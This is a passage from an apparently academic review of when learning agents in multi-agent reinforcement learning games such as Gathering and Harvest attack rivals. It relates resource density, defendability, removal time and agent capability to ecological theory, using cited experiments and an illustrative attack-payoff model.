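That extension comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, and for ten agents that can each be peaceful or aggressive, it has 1,024 cells. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a Schelling diagram, which plots one agent's payoff against the number of others that cooperate. One curve shows what the agent gets if it cooperates, and the other shows what it gets if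 it defects. Ten agents need only 20 points, and two agents need four, which are the R, S, T and P of the original matrix. Greed now means that an agent gets more by defecting when many others cooperate, and fear means that it gets more by defecting when few do.

Hughes and colleagues also obtained their policies differently, by making some agents in a game called Harvest cooperate: these agents were prevented from picking apples where few were left. This makes it clearer which behaviour each curve represents than if the agents had been sorted by training environment.

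But they also replaced the beam that removes a player with one that imposes a fine. A fined agent stays in the game and keeps eating, so the shot frees no apples unless the fine changes how the target behaves. Conflict in these versions is therefore evidence about punishment, but it provides little evidence about when agents will disable competitors.

Other environments also let players remove each other. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), one hit removes a player for 50 steps, and neither player gains or loses reward from the hit itself. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes a game in which nine players claim territory by painting it and can remove rivals with a beam. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) keeps Gathering's rule that two hits remove a player, and applies it to ten agents with policies written by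 language models.

In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), shooting still neither earns nor loses points, but the beam reaches only two squares ahead and needs a moment to recharge. An attacker therefore has to get close, and a miss gives its rival time to escape or shoot back. Both changes make an attack take longer, so the rival has to be removed for longer before attacking is worthwhile.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) introduced the most consequential change to the game, within months of the original experiment. A hit removes an agent for 25 steps, but apples no longer return after a fixed delay. Instead, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it, so agents that eat too fast can destroy their own supply.

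## What changes with many agents and a resource that can run out?

Fish stocks and pastures can collapse if their users take too much, so removing a rival might protect the future supply as well as leave more food now. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, explored this with twelve agents that learned independently by the same method as the Gathering agents.

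At every step, each place where an apple can grow has a chance of producing one that depends on the number of apples within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If agents strip an area of apples, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Suppose, for simplicity, that a patch has ten growing places that all count as neighbours. With five apples left, the five empty places together produce an average of 0.5 apples per step, but with only two left, the eight empty places produce 0.08. An agent with the patch to itself would do best to leave about half the apples unpicked, and a single agent on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably.

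Each of the twelve agents also had a beam like the one in Gathering, but five squares wide, and a single hit disabled an agent for 25 steps.

One agent's score doesn't reveal whether the group is ruining its food supply, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the whole group:

- Efficiency is the total number of apples collected per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount.
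- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest gives about 500, and one that stops halfway through the episode gives about 250.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, so it is 12 if nobody is hit.

Each hit lowers the peace score by 0.025, so a score of 9 would mean about 120 hits per episode. Shots that miss don't affect this score, though they do count in Gathering's measure of aggression. Accidental hits in a crowd still lower the peace score.

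### How attack returned after agents had given it up

Learning went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate the apples they came across and left plenty uneaten. Firing brought them no benefit, and they soon fired less. Part of that decline may have come from the training schedule, which reduced the share of random actions, as it did in Gathering.

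The agents then became so good at collecting apples that they stripped the map about 500 steps into each episode. At their low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

From about episode 1,500, the agents began to attack, at first when apples were very scarce and disabling a rival left food for the attacker. With more training, they also attacked when apples were more plentiful. The total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level, because fewer agents were eating at any one time and the apples could regrow. Without the beam, the agents' final policies were much less sustainable.

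The agents therefore helped create the scarcity that made attacking worthwhile. Someone who measured apple density early in training would have found plenty of food and might have predicted lasting peace. The later attacks amid greater abundance are harder to explain. The agents may have learned to aim better, so that each attack took less time, or to remove rivals before the supply ran low. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

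*Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a version of this game called Harvest, attributes the recovery to excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. But agents can also preserve the apples without removing each other. In the version of Harvest in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit moves an agent to a random starting place, so the number of harvesters stays the same. Early in training, the agents depleted the apples before the episode ended, but they later learned to keep the supply going until the end. However, their training method was designed to promote fairness, so agents that each pursue only their own reward might not learn the same restraint.

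### The run with one armed agent

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether it would take over part of the map. The armed agent learned to use the beam to keep others out of a particular area. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the unarmed agents, kept that part well stocked with apples, and collected more than they did. The other eleven had most of the map but generally depleted its apples.

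Exclusion can conserve a resource because it lets the agent that holds back collect the benefit, so the armed agent did not need to care about the group to conserve its supply. Suppose that leaving one apple uneaten leads to three extra apples later. An agent with sole access gets all three, so it should wait if it cares enough about future rewards. If twelve agents share the area equally, the one that waits can expect only a quarter of an apple in return, and a rival may eat the apple it left, so it should eat the apple at once.

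The unarmed agents lost feeding time whenever a shot disabled them, and they lost access to the best-preserved food. Keeping them out of one area also left more of them competing in the rest of the map. But they would probably have collected more if they had harvested their own area less heavily, so the income gap reflects their overharvesting as well as the harm from attacks.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to hold a territory if it has a large advantage, but the researchers built that advantage in. They also used a Schelling diagram to examine what an agent should do when others have the beam too. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, however many of the others used it. The only equilibrium was for all twelve to use it, although the average harvest was highest when five did.

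Surprisingly, attacking was worthwhile even with so many agents. In the simple equal-sharing model with twelve agents, removing a rival for 25 steps justifies an attack that takes only about two steps. A wide beam helps, and an agent on a large map may have only one or two rivals nearby, which would justify a much longer attack.

Regrowth also increases the benefit of removing a rival. Suppose twelve agents collect 120 apples between them, or 10 each. If one is removed and the total stays the same, each survivor gets 10.9. If the apples recover enough to raise the total to 132, each gets 12, so the gain per survivor rises from 0.9 to 2. The attacker still shares this gain with agents that did nothing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports that in the territory game Rooms, a visitor among aggressive agents often does best to move in after others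 have fought.

### Walls and doorways

Perolat and colleagues also varied how easy the food was to defend. All twelve agents had the beam, and the apples grew in four regions. In one map, each region had walls and a single entrance. Another map added two more entrances to each region, and a third had no walls. All three maps had the same number and arrangement of apples, so the food supply could not explain differences in the results.

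The agents' harvests were more unequal where regions had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take a large share of the apples for a long time, although others eventually caught up. On a fourth map, where the apples in one region were closer together and so regrew faster, the early leader kept its advantage. On the maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

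This fits the idea that agents monopolise food more when it is easier to defend, but the researchers reported only inequality on these maps, not how often agents attacked. A single doorway might increase attacks because it is worth guarding, or reduce them because a few well-placed shots are enough to guard it.

*Melting Pot 2.0* includes a version in which the apple-growing area has two entrances and two agents must work together to defend it. Each must also trust its partner not to overharvest, which a sole owner does not have to do. In one test, the outsiders never fire and are easy to keep out, but will deplete the apples if they get in. The suite uses these situations to test cooperation and does not compare attack rates between them.

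### Roles among identical agents

The first agent to learn keeps its advantage, which raises the question of whether identical agents need to behave alike. In the Hawk-Dove game, one side can be consistently aggressive while the other gives way, even if neither is stronger.

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents on a game of this kind. Each round paired the agents at random, and each agent knew only which opponent it faced. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk gained 5 points and the dove lost 2. Two doves scored nothing, and two hawks lost 10 points each.

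If the agents could not tell one another apart, the symmetric equilibrium would be for each to play hawk in 5 rounds out of 13, with an average loss of 0.77 points each. Two agents that settle into fixed roles together gain 3 points instead of losing about 1.5. The subordinate loses 2 every time, which is worse than its average in the symmetric equilibrium, but it would lose 10 if it challenged a rival that always played hawk.

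The agents learned such roles and formed dominance hierarchies. Across 300 groups, the researchers found 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. If every pair had settled its roles by an independent coin toss, only about 2% of hierarchies would have had no cycles. An agent that learned to play hawk against one opponent therefore probably became more likely to do so against others. Which agent ranked highest seems to have been arbitrary, since 300 random draws from the 720 possible rank orders of six agents would give about 245 different ones.

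Rachum and colleagues then added noise to the agents' information about who their opponents were. The less accurately agents could identify their opponents, the weaker the dominance relationships became. This supports the idea that learned restraint towards particular rivals depends on being able to recognise them.

The hierarchies also survived changes in membership. When two trained agents joined four untrained ones, the newcomers' relationships with each other matched those of the agents they had replaced in a median of 80% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trained agents presumably gave way to newcomers in high-ranking places and played hawk against those in low-ranking ones, which may have taught each newcomer how to treat the rest. So removing a dominant rival may achieve little if its replacement learns the same role.

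However, playing hawk in this game requires no aim and disables nobody, and the game has no food supply to vary. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, found similar roles in a game where agents had to learn how to move. Two deep Q-learning agents had to cross a 64-by-64 grid. They received a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for each step and a large one for colliding.

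The agents' starting positions were symmetric, but one learned to go straight across and the other learned to avoid it. The second agent stepped aside when they started opposite each other and waited when their paths crossed at right angles. The agent that found the reward first took the straight path, and once it did so reliably, the other could only lose by doing the same. Neither agent could attack, so the "hawk" was aggressive only in refusing to give way. But the result shows how chance early in training can produce lasting differences between agents with the same abilities. If this also happens in games with a beam, an average attack rate could hide one agent that attacks constantly and another that has learned to stay away.

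### Much larger populations

*MAgent* can simulate up to a million agents on one server. In its gathering game, trained agents first rushed to the food, but tried to kill each other when two came close. The paper gives no attack rates, does not vary the amount of food, and includes no comparison without killing. The agents may have fought at close range because attacking was worthwhile only when it took little time, or simply because they met where the food was.

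In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that had no reward and did not learn during their lives. Each agent had a small neural network and needed water, energy and biomass (body material) to survive and reproduce. Offspring inherited their parent's network with random changes. An attack killed every agent in a block of nine squares in front of the attacker, which could then eat the resources its victims dropped.

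The researchers compared agents that could see nearby squares with "blind" agents that could not, in worlds of different sizes:

| World size (squares) | Average population, sighted | Attacks as a share of actions, sighted | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
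| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Sighted agents killed about as efficiently in the smallest world as in the largest, so these figures do not show that predation emerged only at large scales, although Bejjani and colleagues emphasise that some behaviours did. Sighted agents' advantage over blind agents grew with scale, and populations became more stable. Blind agents' kill rates are hard to interpret because these agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where even a badly aimed attack could kill several of them.

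The largest world had almost 60 times as many sighted agents as the smallest, but attacks rose only from 1.1% to 1.5% of actions. Density stayed at about six or seven agents per hundred squares. One would expect this if attack depends more on how many rivals are within reach than on how many exist.

The agents attacked less when killing took longer. Halving the damage let a healthy victim survive one hit, and attacks became rarer and less deadly. The population grew, and agents spent more of their time moving and eating. Halving the damage again made little difference.

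These agents are still a poor model of animals defending food. A victim's body was food, so an agent could benefit from killing another that would never have competed with it. In Gathering, by contrast, disabling a rival gains an agent only the apples the rival would have eaten.

### The untested dome

No published experiment appears to have tested whether attacks between learning agents are most frequent at an intermediate resource density. The Gathering results fit only the part of this pattern where attacks become less frequent as density rises. The twelve-agent game cannot settle the question either, because attacks there both respond to the density of apples and increase it. Bejjani and colleagues varied the supply of resources, but only in populations that could not attack.

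*How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila* reports this kind of test on pairs of male fruit flies. Aggression rose as the food patch grew to 707 square millimetres, then gradually fell as it grew to 2,376. A larger patch provides more food but is also harder to guard, so either difference could explain the decline. An experiment with learning agents could vary the amount of food and the difficulty of guarding it separately.

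*Coevolution of competing systems* (2009) reports the closest result in artificial agents. It simulated the evolution of systems that could release inhibitors to reduce their competitors' production. When supply was between scarcity and abundance, calm periods alternated with highly aggressive ones. As supply increased further, the aggressive periods became rarer and shorter, and near full supply, selection no longer favored aggression. This resembles a dome-shaped relationship between supply and aggression, but the systems evolved instead of learning within their lifetimes.

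Several studies from 2026 directly vary scarcity or population density but leave out attack. In *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026), population density affects how many agents choose a costly, high-effort strategy. This is closer to scramble competition than to attack. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents decide only whether to try to use a shared resource. Learning made overload worse when the resource was scarce, but no agent could keep another out.

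A third 2026 study includes fights and varies the features that matter most here, but its animals follow fixed rules. González, Abramson and Laguna (2026), in *Energy, space and competition*, simulated male guanacos and vicuñas, South American relatives of the camel, competing for territory. A male tries to take a square from its owner if

p × ΔB > (1 − p) × C

where p is his chance of winning, ΔB is the energy he would gain from the square after the extra patrolling, and C is what he loses if defeated. Heavier males are more likely to win. A male of 120 kilograms has a 70% chance against one of 80, so he attacks if the gain is more than 43% of the possible loss. The lighter male needs a gain of more than 233% of it.

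With C set to zero, more males lost their territories as food became richer and more evenly spread. When food was poor or confined to isolated spots, most males kept small territories because they rarely met. Territory sizes were most unequal at intermediate levels, but exclusion kept rising beyond them, until at the highest levels only a few males were left. Adding males also increased exclusion, while raising C reduced it, mainly because heavy males stopped taking risks against rivals of similar size.

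González and colleagues did not report the number of fights, so exclusion is only an indirect measure of attack. But their males never have enough food, because they benefit from taking another square whenever it yields more energy than they spend patrolling and fighting for it. They can also hold as much land as they can patrol at an energy gain, so they lack the limit on collecting speed that can make attack pointless for Gathering agents when apples are abundant.

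## Can the ecological variables be read off a learning environment?

González and colleagues could calculate what every attack was worth because they wrote the rule by which each simulated animal decided to attack. The designers of a learning environment specify only its settings, such as how long an apple takes to reappear or how far a beam reaches. Applying ecology to such an environment first requires working out which setting corresponds to which ecological variable. Some of these variables can't be read from the settings because they depend on how well the agents have learned to play.

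### Matching variables to settings

| Ecological variable | Setting an experimenter can change | What it changes for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Resource density | Respawn delay; number of places where apples grow | How much food there is to take over |
| Economic defendability | Clumping of food; walls and entrances; reach of the weapon | How much of that food one agent can hold |
| Cost in time | Hits needed; pause between shots | Apples missed while attacking |
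| Cost in fees | Penalty for attacking | Fixed loss per attack |
| Cost of retaliation | Whether the rival can hit back, and what a hit does | Risk of being removed |
| Duration of exclusion | Removal time | How long the attacker has the food to itself |
| Asymmetry between rivals | Who can attack; differences in size or speed | Chance of winning |

Density depends on the number of places where apples grow as well as the respawn delay. If a map has M such places and each takes N steps to produce a new apple, at most M/N apples can appear per step. Gallego's version of Gathering has about 120 places and a delay of 25 steps, so at most 4.8 apples appear per step, or 0.48 for each of ten agents. A map with ten places and the same delay would produce at most 0.4 apples per step in total. In the common-pool game of Perolat and colleagues, no setting fixes the density, because regrowth depends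 on how many apples the agents have left uneaten.

How clumped food is and how far weapons reach both affect how easily the food can be defended. In the HarvestPatch map, apples grow in separate patches, and an apple's regrowth depends only on the others in its patch, so an agent that holds a patch controls that patch's future supply. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, agents on this map fire a beam that covers only nine squares and takes four steps to recharge. Perolat and colleagues describe a beam 5 squares wide and 20 long, which covers 100. A longer beam makes food easier to defend only if it helps the owner more than the intruder, who can also fire from further away.

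Environments with the same name can have different weapons. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), the HarvestPatch beam takes 50 points from its target and 1 from its user, whereas the beam in the other version removes its target and takes no points from its user. An experimenter who knew only the map could not predict whether an attack would free up any apples.

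Some environments reward attacks directly. In *Neural MMO* (2019), an environment for large populations of agents, each point of damage transfers a point of food and a point of water from the target to the attacker. Such an attack is not purely instrumental, since it would benefit the attacker even if the victim never competed for food. Retaliation can also be severe. A close-range attack kills its target in one blow, but only if the attacker strikes first.

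### An illustrative model of one attack

A simple model of two agents shows how these settings combine. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from an experiment.

Apples appear at a rate of L per step, and each agent can collect at most m per step. If both collect peacefully, each gets

s = min(m, L/2)

apples per step. An agent on its own gets

a = min(m, L)

An attack takes k steps, during which the attacker collects nothing. With probability p it removes the rival for T steps, and with probability q the rival removes the attacker for T steps instead. Each attack also has a fixed cost, c. Compared with collecting peacefully, the attacker's net gain is

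pT(a − s) − (k + qT)s − c

Here pT(a − s) is the extra food the attacker can expect while its rival is away, and (k + qT)s is the food it can expect to miss while attacking or out of the game itself.

Suppose that m = 0.8, T = 25, p = 0.8, q = 0.1, k = 5 and c = 1. The net gain then depends on density as follows:

| Apples per step (L) | Shared income (s) | Sole income (a) | Net gain from attack (apples) |
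|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −7.0 |

When L is at most 0.8, the net gain from attacking is 6.25L − 1, which is positive if L is above 0.16. When L is between 0.8 and 1.6, the net gain is 15 − 13.75L, which is positive if L is below about 1.09. In this model, attacking therefore produces a net gain only when L is between a lower threshold of 0.16 and an upper threshold of about 1.09.

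The upper threshold exists because once L reaches 1.6, each agent already collects food as fast as it can, so removing the rival adds nothing. The lower threshold exists because an agent loses a fixed amount by disabling its rival, however little food there is to win. The gain from removing the rival is largest when L equals m, where one agent can just collect everything that appears.

An experimenter chooses only some of these quantities, namely T, any fee included in c, and the ceiling on L. But m depends on how well the agents collect apples, and k, p and q depend on how well they aim, dodge and shoot back. Researchers can measure these values by running trained agents against each other, but further training may change them.

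### Why longer removals made agents more aggressive

The agents trained by Leibo and colleagues fired more when removals lasted longer. This does not contradict the Hawk-Dove game, in which Hawks become rarer as the harm from fighting rises. Leibo and colleagues called removal time "conflict-cost", but it is not a cost in the ecological sense, because a longer removal harms the removed agent and benefits the one that removed it.

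Removal time appears twice in the formula, once as a gain and once as a loss. When one agent can collect all the food, removing the rival doubles the attacker's income, so a − s equals s. Each extra step of removal then changes the net gain by (p − q)s, which is positive if the attacker is more likely to remove its rival than to be removed. With the base numbers and L = 0.8, each extra step adds 0.28 apples.

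| Removal time (T) | Net gain at L = 0.8 | Densities at which attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.6 | None |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 0.16 to 1.09 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 0.07 to 1.24 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 0.03 to 1.33 |

With a removal time of 5, the attacker can expect to gain 1.6 apples, but it loses 2.2 in missed collecting and another 1 to the fixed penalty. Longer removals make attacking worthwhile, and over a wider range of densities. This would explain why Leibo and colleagues' agents became more aggressive when "conflict-cost" increased. The distance that losers fled had a similar role in Hinsch and colleagues' simulation, and they point out that it directly determines the benefit of winning.

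Longer removals can still harm an agent that usually loses. If p is smaller than q, they make attacking less attractive, so an agent with poor aim should attack less as removals lengthen. Leibo and colleagues did not test this, because they gave both agents the same abilities.

The formula also counts only the removals that the attack provokes. If the rival was going to fire anyway, attacking first might make the attacker less likely to be removed. In that case q would be negative, and longer removals may promote attack both by keeping the rival away from the resources for longer and by making it more valuable for the attacker to avoid its own removal.

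A penalty for being hit, or damage that lasts after the agent returns, would be closer to the ecologists' C. Raising either would make a failed attack worse without giving a successful attacker more time alone with the food.

### How well do the predictions hold?

| Prediction | Evidence from learning agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attack stops when food is very abundant | Agents did not learn to attack at very high abundance in Gathering | Confirmed |
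| Longer exclusion increases attack | Firing rose with removal time in Gathering | Confirmed in one study |
| Attack stops when food is very scarce | No clear test with a fixed cost per attack | Untried |
| Defendable food increases attack | Single entrances made incomes less equal, but attack rates are missing | Not tested directly |
| Fees and retaliation reduce attack | No comparison across a range of either | Largely untried |
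| An advantage over rivals increases attack | Larger agents bit smaller ones in one simulation | Supported, but partly built in |
| The environment determines how much agents attack | Different algorithms produced frequent or rare killing in one game | Fails |

The upper threshold is the clearest success, but it is consistent with aggression either declining steadily as density increases or rising and then falling. Only the behaviour of agents at very low densities can distinguish the two patterns.

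Gathering could not have shown the lower threshold, because attacking in it has no fixed cost. An attacker loses only the apples it would otherwise have collected, so its losses shrink along with its gains as apples become scarcer. With c = 0 in the model, the net gain at low densities is 6.25L, which is positive however small L is. Each unit of fixed cost raises the lower threshold by 0.16 apples per step, and with a fixed cost of 5 or more, attacking yields no net gain at any density. So the lack of a decline in Gathering is not evidence against the ecological prediction.

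Several environments penalize attackers but would still make poor tests. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if agents clean a river, an agent loses 1 point for firing a beam that can remove a rival for 25 steps. The rival also loses 50 points, and removing an agent that cleans the river may reduce the supply of apples. The Survivor game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* penalizes agents for attacking alone but rewards group attacks.

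Starvation could also create a lower threshold, as it does for the sunbird. Agents in *Neural MMO* start with 32 units each of food and water and use one of each per time step. An agent that finds neither runs out after 32 steps, then loses 2 of its 10 health points per step and dies five steps later. But because attacks there also transfer food and water to the attacker, hunger might make agents attack more. Testing for the threshold would require an environment where agents can starve but attacks don't provide food or water.

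Even a clean experiment could produce a misleading decline. In the base example without a fixed cost, removing a rival for 25 steps when L is 0.05 brings only about 0.6 extra apples. An agent might not notice such a small gain and so never learn to attack, even though attacking would bring in more apples. Researchers could check for this by taking agents that learned to attack in a different environment, placing them in this one, and comparing their income with that of peaceful agents.

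### What do clumping and size differences do?

*Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated fish that find food and each other by sensing electric fields. Like Perolat and colleagues' earlier comparison of maps, it measured how unequally agents shared food but not how the food's layout affected attack. The experiment rewarded each agent for eating. A successful bite slightly reduced the biter's reward and penalised the victim. It did not disable the victim, so biting was closer to chasing a rival away than to removing it.

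The fish ate more when food was in patches than when it was spread evenly, but inequality in intake did not differ significantly between the two. Increasing the number of patches from one to five made intake more equal, whether or not the total amount of food also rose. This fits the idea that one animal can more easily monopolise a single patch than several. But Singh and colleagues tested agents that had already trained in a mixture of patchy and uniform arenas, so the comparison shows how one trained policy responds to different layouts. Agents that trained with only one layout might have learned a different policy.

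Size had a clearer effect on aggression. Larger agents directed more bites at smaller ones. A larger intruder displaced an agent that was already feeding at a patch. Agents of equal size often shared the patch, and a smaller intruder approached less directly and got less access. A difference in strength therefore seems to affect both who attacks and who gives way.

But Singh and colleagues built part of this advantage into the environment. Size affected an agent's maximum speed, and a bite from a larger agent brought a greater penalty. If two agents differed in size by 0.5, the larger agent's bite carried 1.5 times the basic penalty and the smaller agent's bite carried half of it. They also trained 20 sets of agents and chose one for detailed study partly because larger agents ate more in it, so they caution that the link between size and food in that set is not an independent finding. They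 did not select for the link between size and biting, which also appeared in the other two top-ranked sets, but their choice may have favoured it indirectly.

An agent could sense a rival's size and direction from up to a metre away by detecting its electric pulses. When the researchers disabled this sense, the agents bit more often and stayed closer together, though they ate about as much in total. This would make sense if a detectable difference in strength normally let the weaker agent withdraw without a fight, as in Maynard Smith and Parker's models. But the agents also lost information about where their rivals were, so they may have bitten more because they met more often. Some of the extra biting may also have been a malfunction, because the agents' networks had trained with the sense intact.

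### When the same environment gives opposite results

The learning algorithm can matter as much as the food supply. *SEA* (2023) compares several learning methods in a game like the gathering game in *MAgent*, with hundreds of agents and thousands of pieces of food. Agents trained with an actor-critic method collected about 70% of the food in the time available, but many died, and those in the middle of the map killed each other over food. Agents trained with deep Q-learning rarely killed other agents and ate little.

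The Q-learning agents may have been peaceful because they had learned less. Their low food intake suggests that they had not found a better strategy. Q-learning does not always produce peaceful agents either. *MAgent* mainly used Q-learning, which performed best in its tests, and its agents tried to kill each other when they came close. The attack rate under one algorithm is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another, even in a similar game.

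Perolat and colleagues' agents are another difficult case, because they first attacked when apples were very scarce and later when apples were more plentiful. This change might be explained by an upper threshold that moves with training, but not by a fixed one. In the model, if the chance of a successful attack rises from 50% to 80%, the upper threshold rises from 0.9 apples per step to 1.09. If so, the densities at which attack was worthwhile depended on the agents' skill, which no environment setting specifies.

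### Why learners miss attacks that would pay

An agent must try an attack before it can learn that attacking increases its reward. A successful attack in Gathering might take a particular sequence of five actions, such as turning, stepping into line and firing twice. An agent that picks randomly among eight actions performs any given sequence of five about once in 33,000 attempts, so it will probably perform this one many times early in training. By the end of training, only one action in ten is random. If the agent's non-random choice would differ from the sequence at every step, it performs the sequence about once in three billion attempts, and training lasts only 40 million steps. An agent that has not learned to attack early may therefore never learn to.

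Agents rediscover attacking much more easily when one shot from a wide beam is enough to remove a rival. Perolat and colleagues' agents still fired at random occasionally after they had given up attacking, and they could learn from a single random hit that a rival's absence left more apples. This may be why they started attacking again late in training.

An agent can also lose apples while learning to attack. In the base example with L = 0.8, attacking produces a net gain only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. A beginner that hits its rival in a quarter of its attempts loses 1.5 apples per attack on average, while an agent that succeeds 80% of the time gains 4. The beginner may learn to avoid attacking before it becomes good enough to benefit.

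*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after a bad first experience and so never finds out that it is usually better than it seemed. The paper also criticises researchers for reporting only the best agent or the average of many training runs. If half the runs produced constant attackers and half produced agents that gave up after early failures, the average would be a moderate level of aggression that no agent showed.

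The way agents choose actions can reduce this problem. In *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, Williams (2006) simulated tribes that competed to build towers and could attack enemies to disrupt their work. The agents were rewarded for placing bricks. Some agents chose actions at random, with higher-rated actions more likely. They outperformed agents that always chose their highest-rated action, which Williams attributes partly to their ability to escape strategies that were good but not the best available.

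### Why learners keep attacks that do not pay

An attack can stop being worthwhile once the rival learns to dodge, which lowers p, or to shoot back, which raises q. An attacker that still learns from old experience may keep attacking for a while after that.

Peace can also make agents vulnerable, because agents that are never attacked get no practice at defending themselves. In one test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, an aggressive newcomer joins eight agents that hold territory. A group that divides the territory fairly but has forgotten how to defend itself does much worse than one that has kept this skill. Attacking a group without this skill is less risky and so more profitable. The danger of retaliation therefore depends on the agents' recent experience as well as on the weapons available.

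Agents can also get stuck in a conflict that benefits neither. Smith and colleagues' agents, for example, kept removing each other in the same step. If one of them stopped firing while its rival continued, it would still spend nearly all its time out of the game. It would earn almost no reward whether it fired or not, so it would have little reason to learn to stop.

### How delay hides the benefit

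In the base example with L = 0.8, attacking gains 4 apples without discounting, but the extra apples arrive after the losses. If the attacker takes the fixed loss at the start, the attack is worth about 3.0 apples with a discount factor of 0.99 and −1.1 with a discount factor of 0.9. In the second case, the agent has a reason to stay peaceful even though the environment is the same.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which action brought the reward. After a successful attack in this example, the agent collects 20 apples in 25 steps, but it would have collected 10 of them anyway. Williams's agents kept a record of only their last 100 decisions. If the benefit of disrupting an enemy's tower came more than 100 decisions later, they could not connect it to the attack, however large the benefit was.

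## Does greater capability make attack more likely?

Besides changing the environment, Leibo and colleagues varied how steeply agents discounted future rewards, how much past experience they stored to learn from, and how large their networks were. In Gathering, agents fired more often if they discounted the future less or had larger networks, and less often if they stored more experience.

The effect of discounting makes sense, because an attack brings in apples only later. The effect of stored experience is harder to interpret. The larger store held the last million steps instead of 100,000, so each agent learned from more encounters with its rival. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helped the agents dodge more than it helped them aim. But a million steps is a thousand episodes, and some of those showed the rival behaving in ways it no longer did. Agents with the larger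 store may have fired less partly because they adapted more slowly.

### The wolf game

The same researchers built a second game, Wolfpack, in which two agents (the wolves) chase a third (the prey). When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and each receives more if both are close. The reward is larger for two because a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers that two could keep away. Defecting means hunting alone. Some wolves learned to cooperate by meeting first and then hunting together, and others by finding the prey and waiting for their partner before catching it.

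| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Less discounting of the future | More firing | More hunting alone |
| More stored experience | Less firing | Less hunting alone |
| Larger network | More firing | Less hunting alone |

Larger networks led agents to attack more in Gathering but cooperate more in Wolfpack, although the payoff matrices of both games include prisoner's dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. An agent that only collects apples in Gathering can almost ignore its rival, and a wolf that hunts alone in Wolfpack can ignore its partner. Shooting a rival and hunting as a pair both require an agent to respond to where the other one is, which takes a larger network.

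If this is right, the effect of network size should depend on how hard it is to attack. When one shot from a wide beam disables a rival, even a small network might learn to attack, and a larger network might mainly help the target dodge. Peace can also take skill. Leibo and colleagues point out that the most efficient peaceful policies in Gathering may need coordination to keep both agents from going for the same apple.

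The study compared only two network sizes, which is too few to show whether aggression keeps rising with size. It also did not vary the difficulty of aiming to test whether that explains why the larger network attacked more. An experiment could do this by making the beam aim itself. If larger networks still attacked more, the difficulty of aiming could not be the whole reason.

### Which skills make attack worthwhile?

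The model of a single attack in the previous section can separate the skills that make up capability. In its base example, attacking produces a net gain if between 0.16 and 1.09 apples appear per step. The upper threshold is the density L at which

pTm − c − (pT + k + qT)L/2 = 0

where m is the most apples an agent can collect per step. Doubling m from 0.8 to 1.6 for both agents raises this threshold to about 2.25. At 1.2 apples per step, for example, slow collectors lose 1.5 apples by attacking, because each already collects three quarters of what it could collect alone. Fast collectors gain 6.5. A supply that is plentiful for slow agents can be worth fighting over for fast ones.

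The next table changes one skill at a time. These figures are illustrative, like those of the base example.

| Change from the base example | Densities at which attack pays (apples per step) | Net gain at L = 0.8 (apples) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 to 1.09 | 4.0 |
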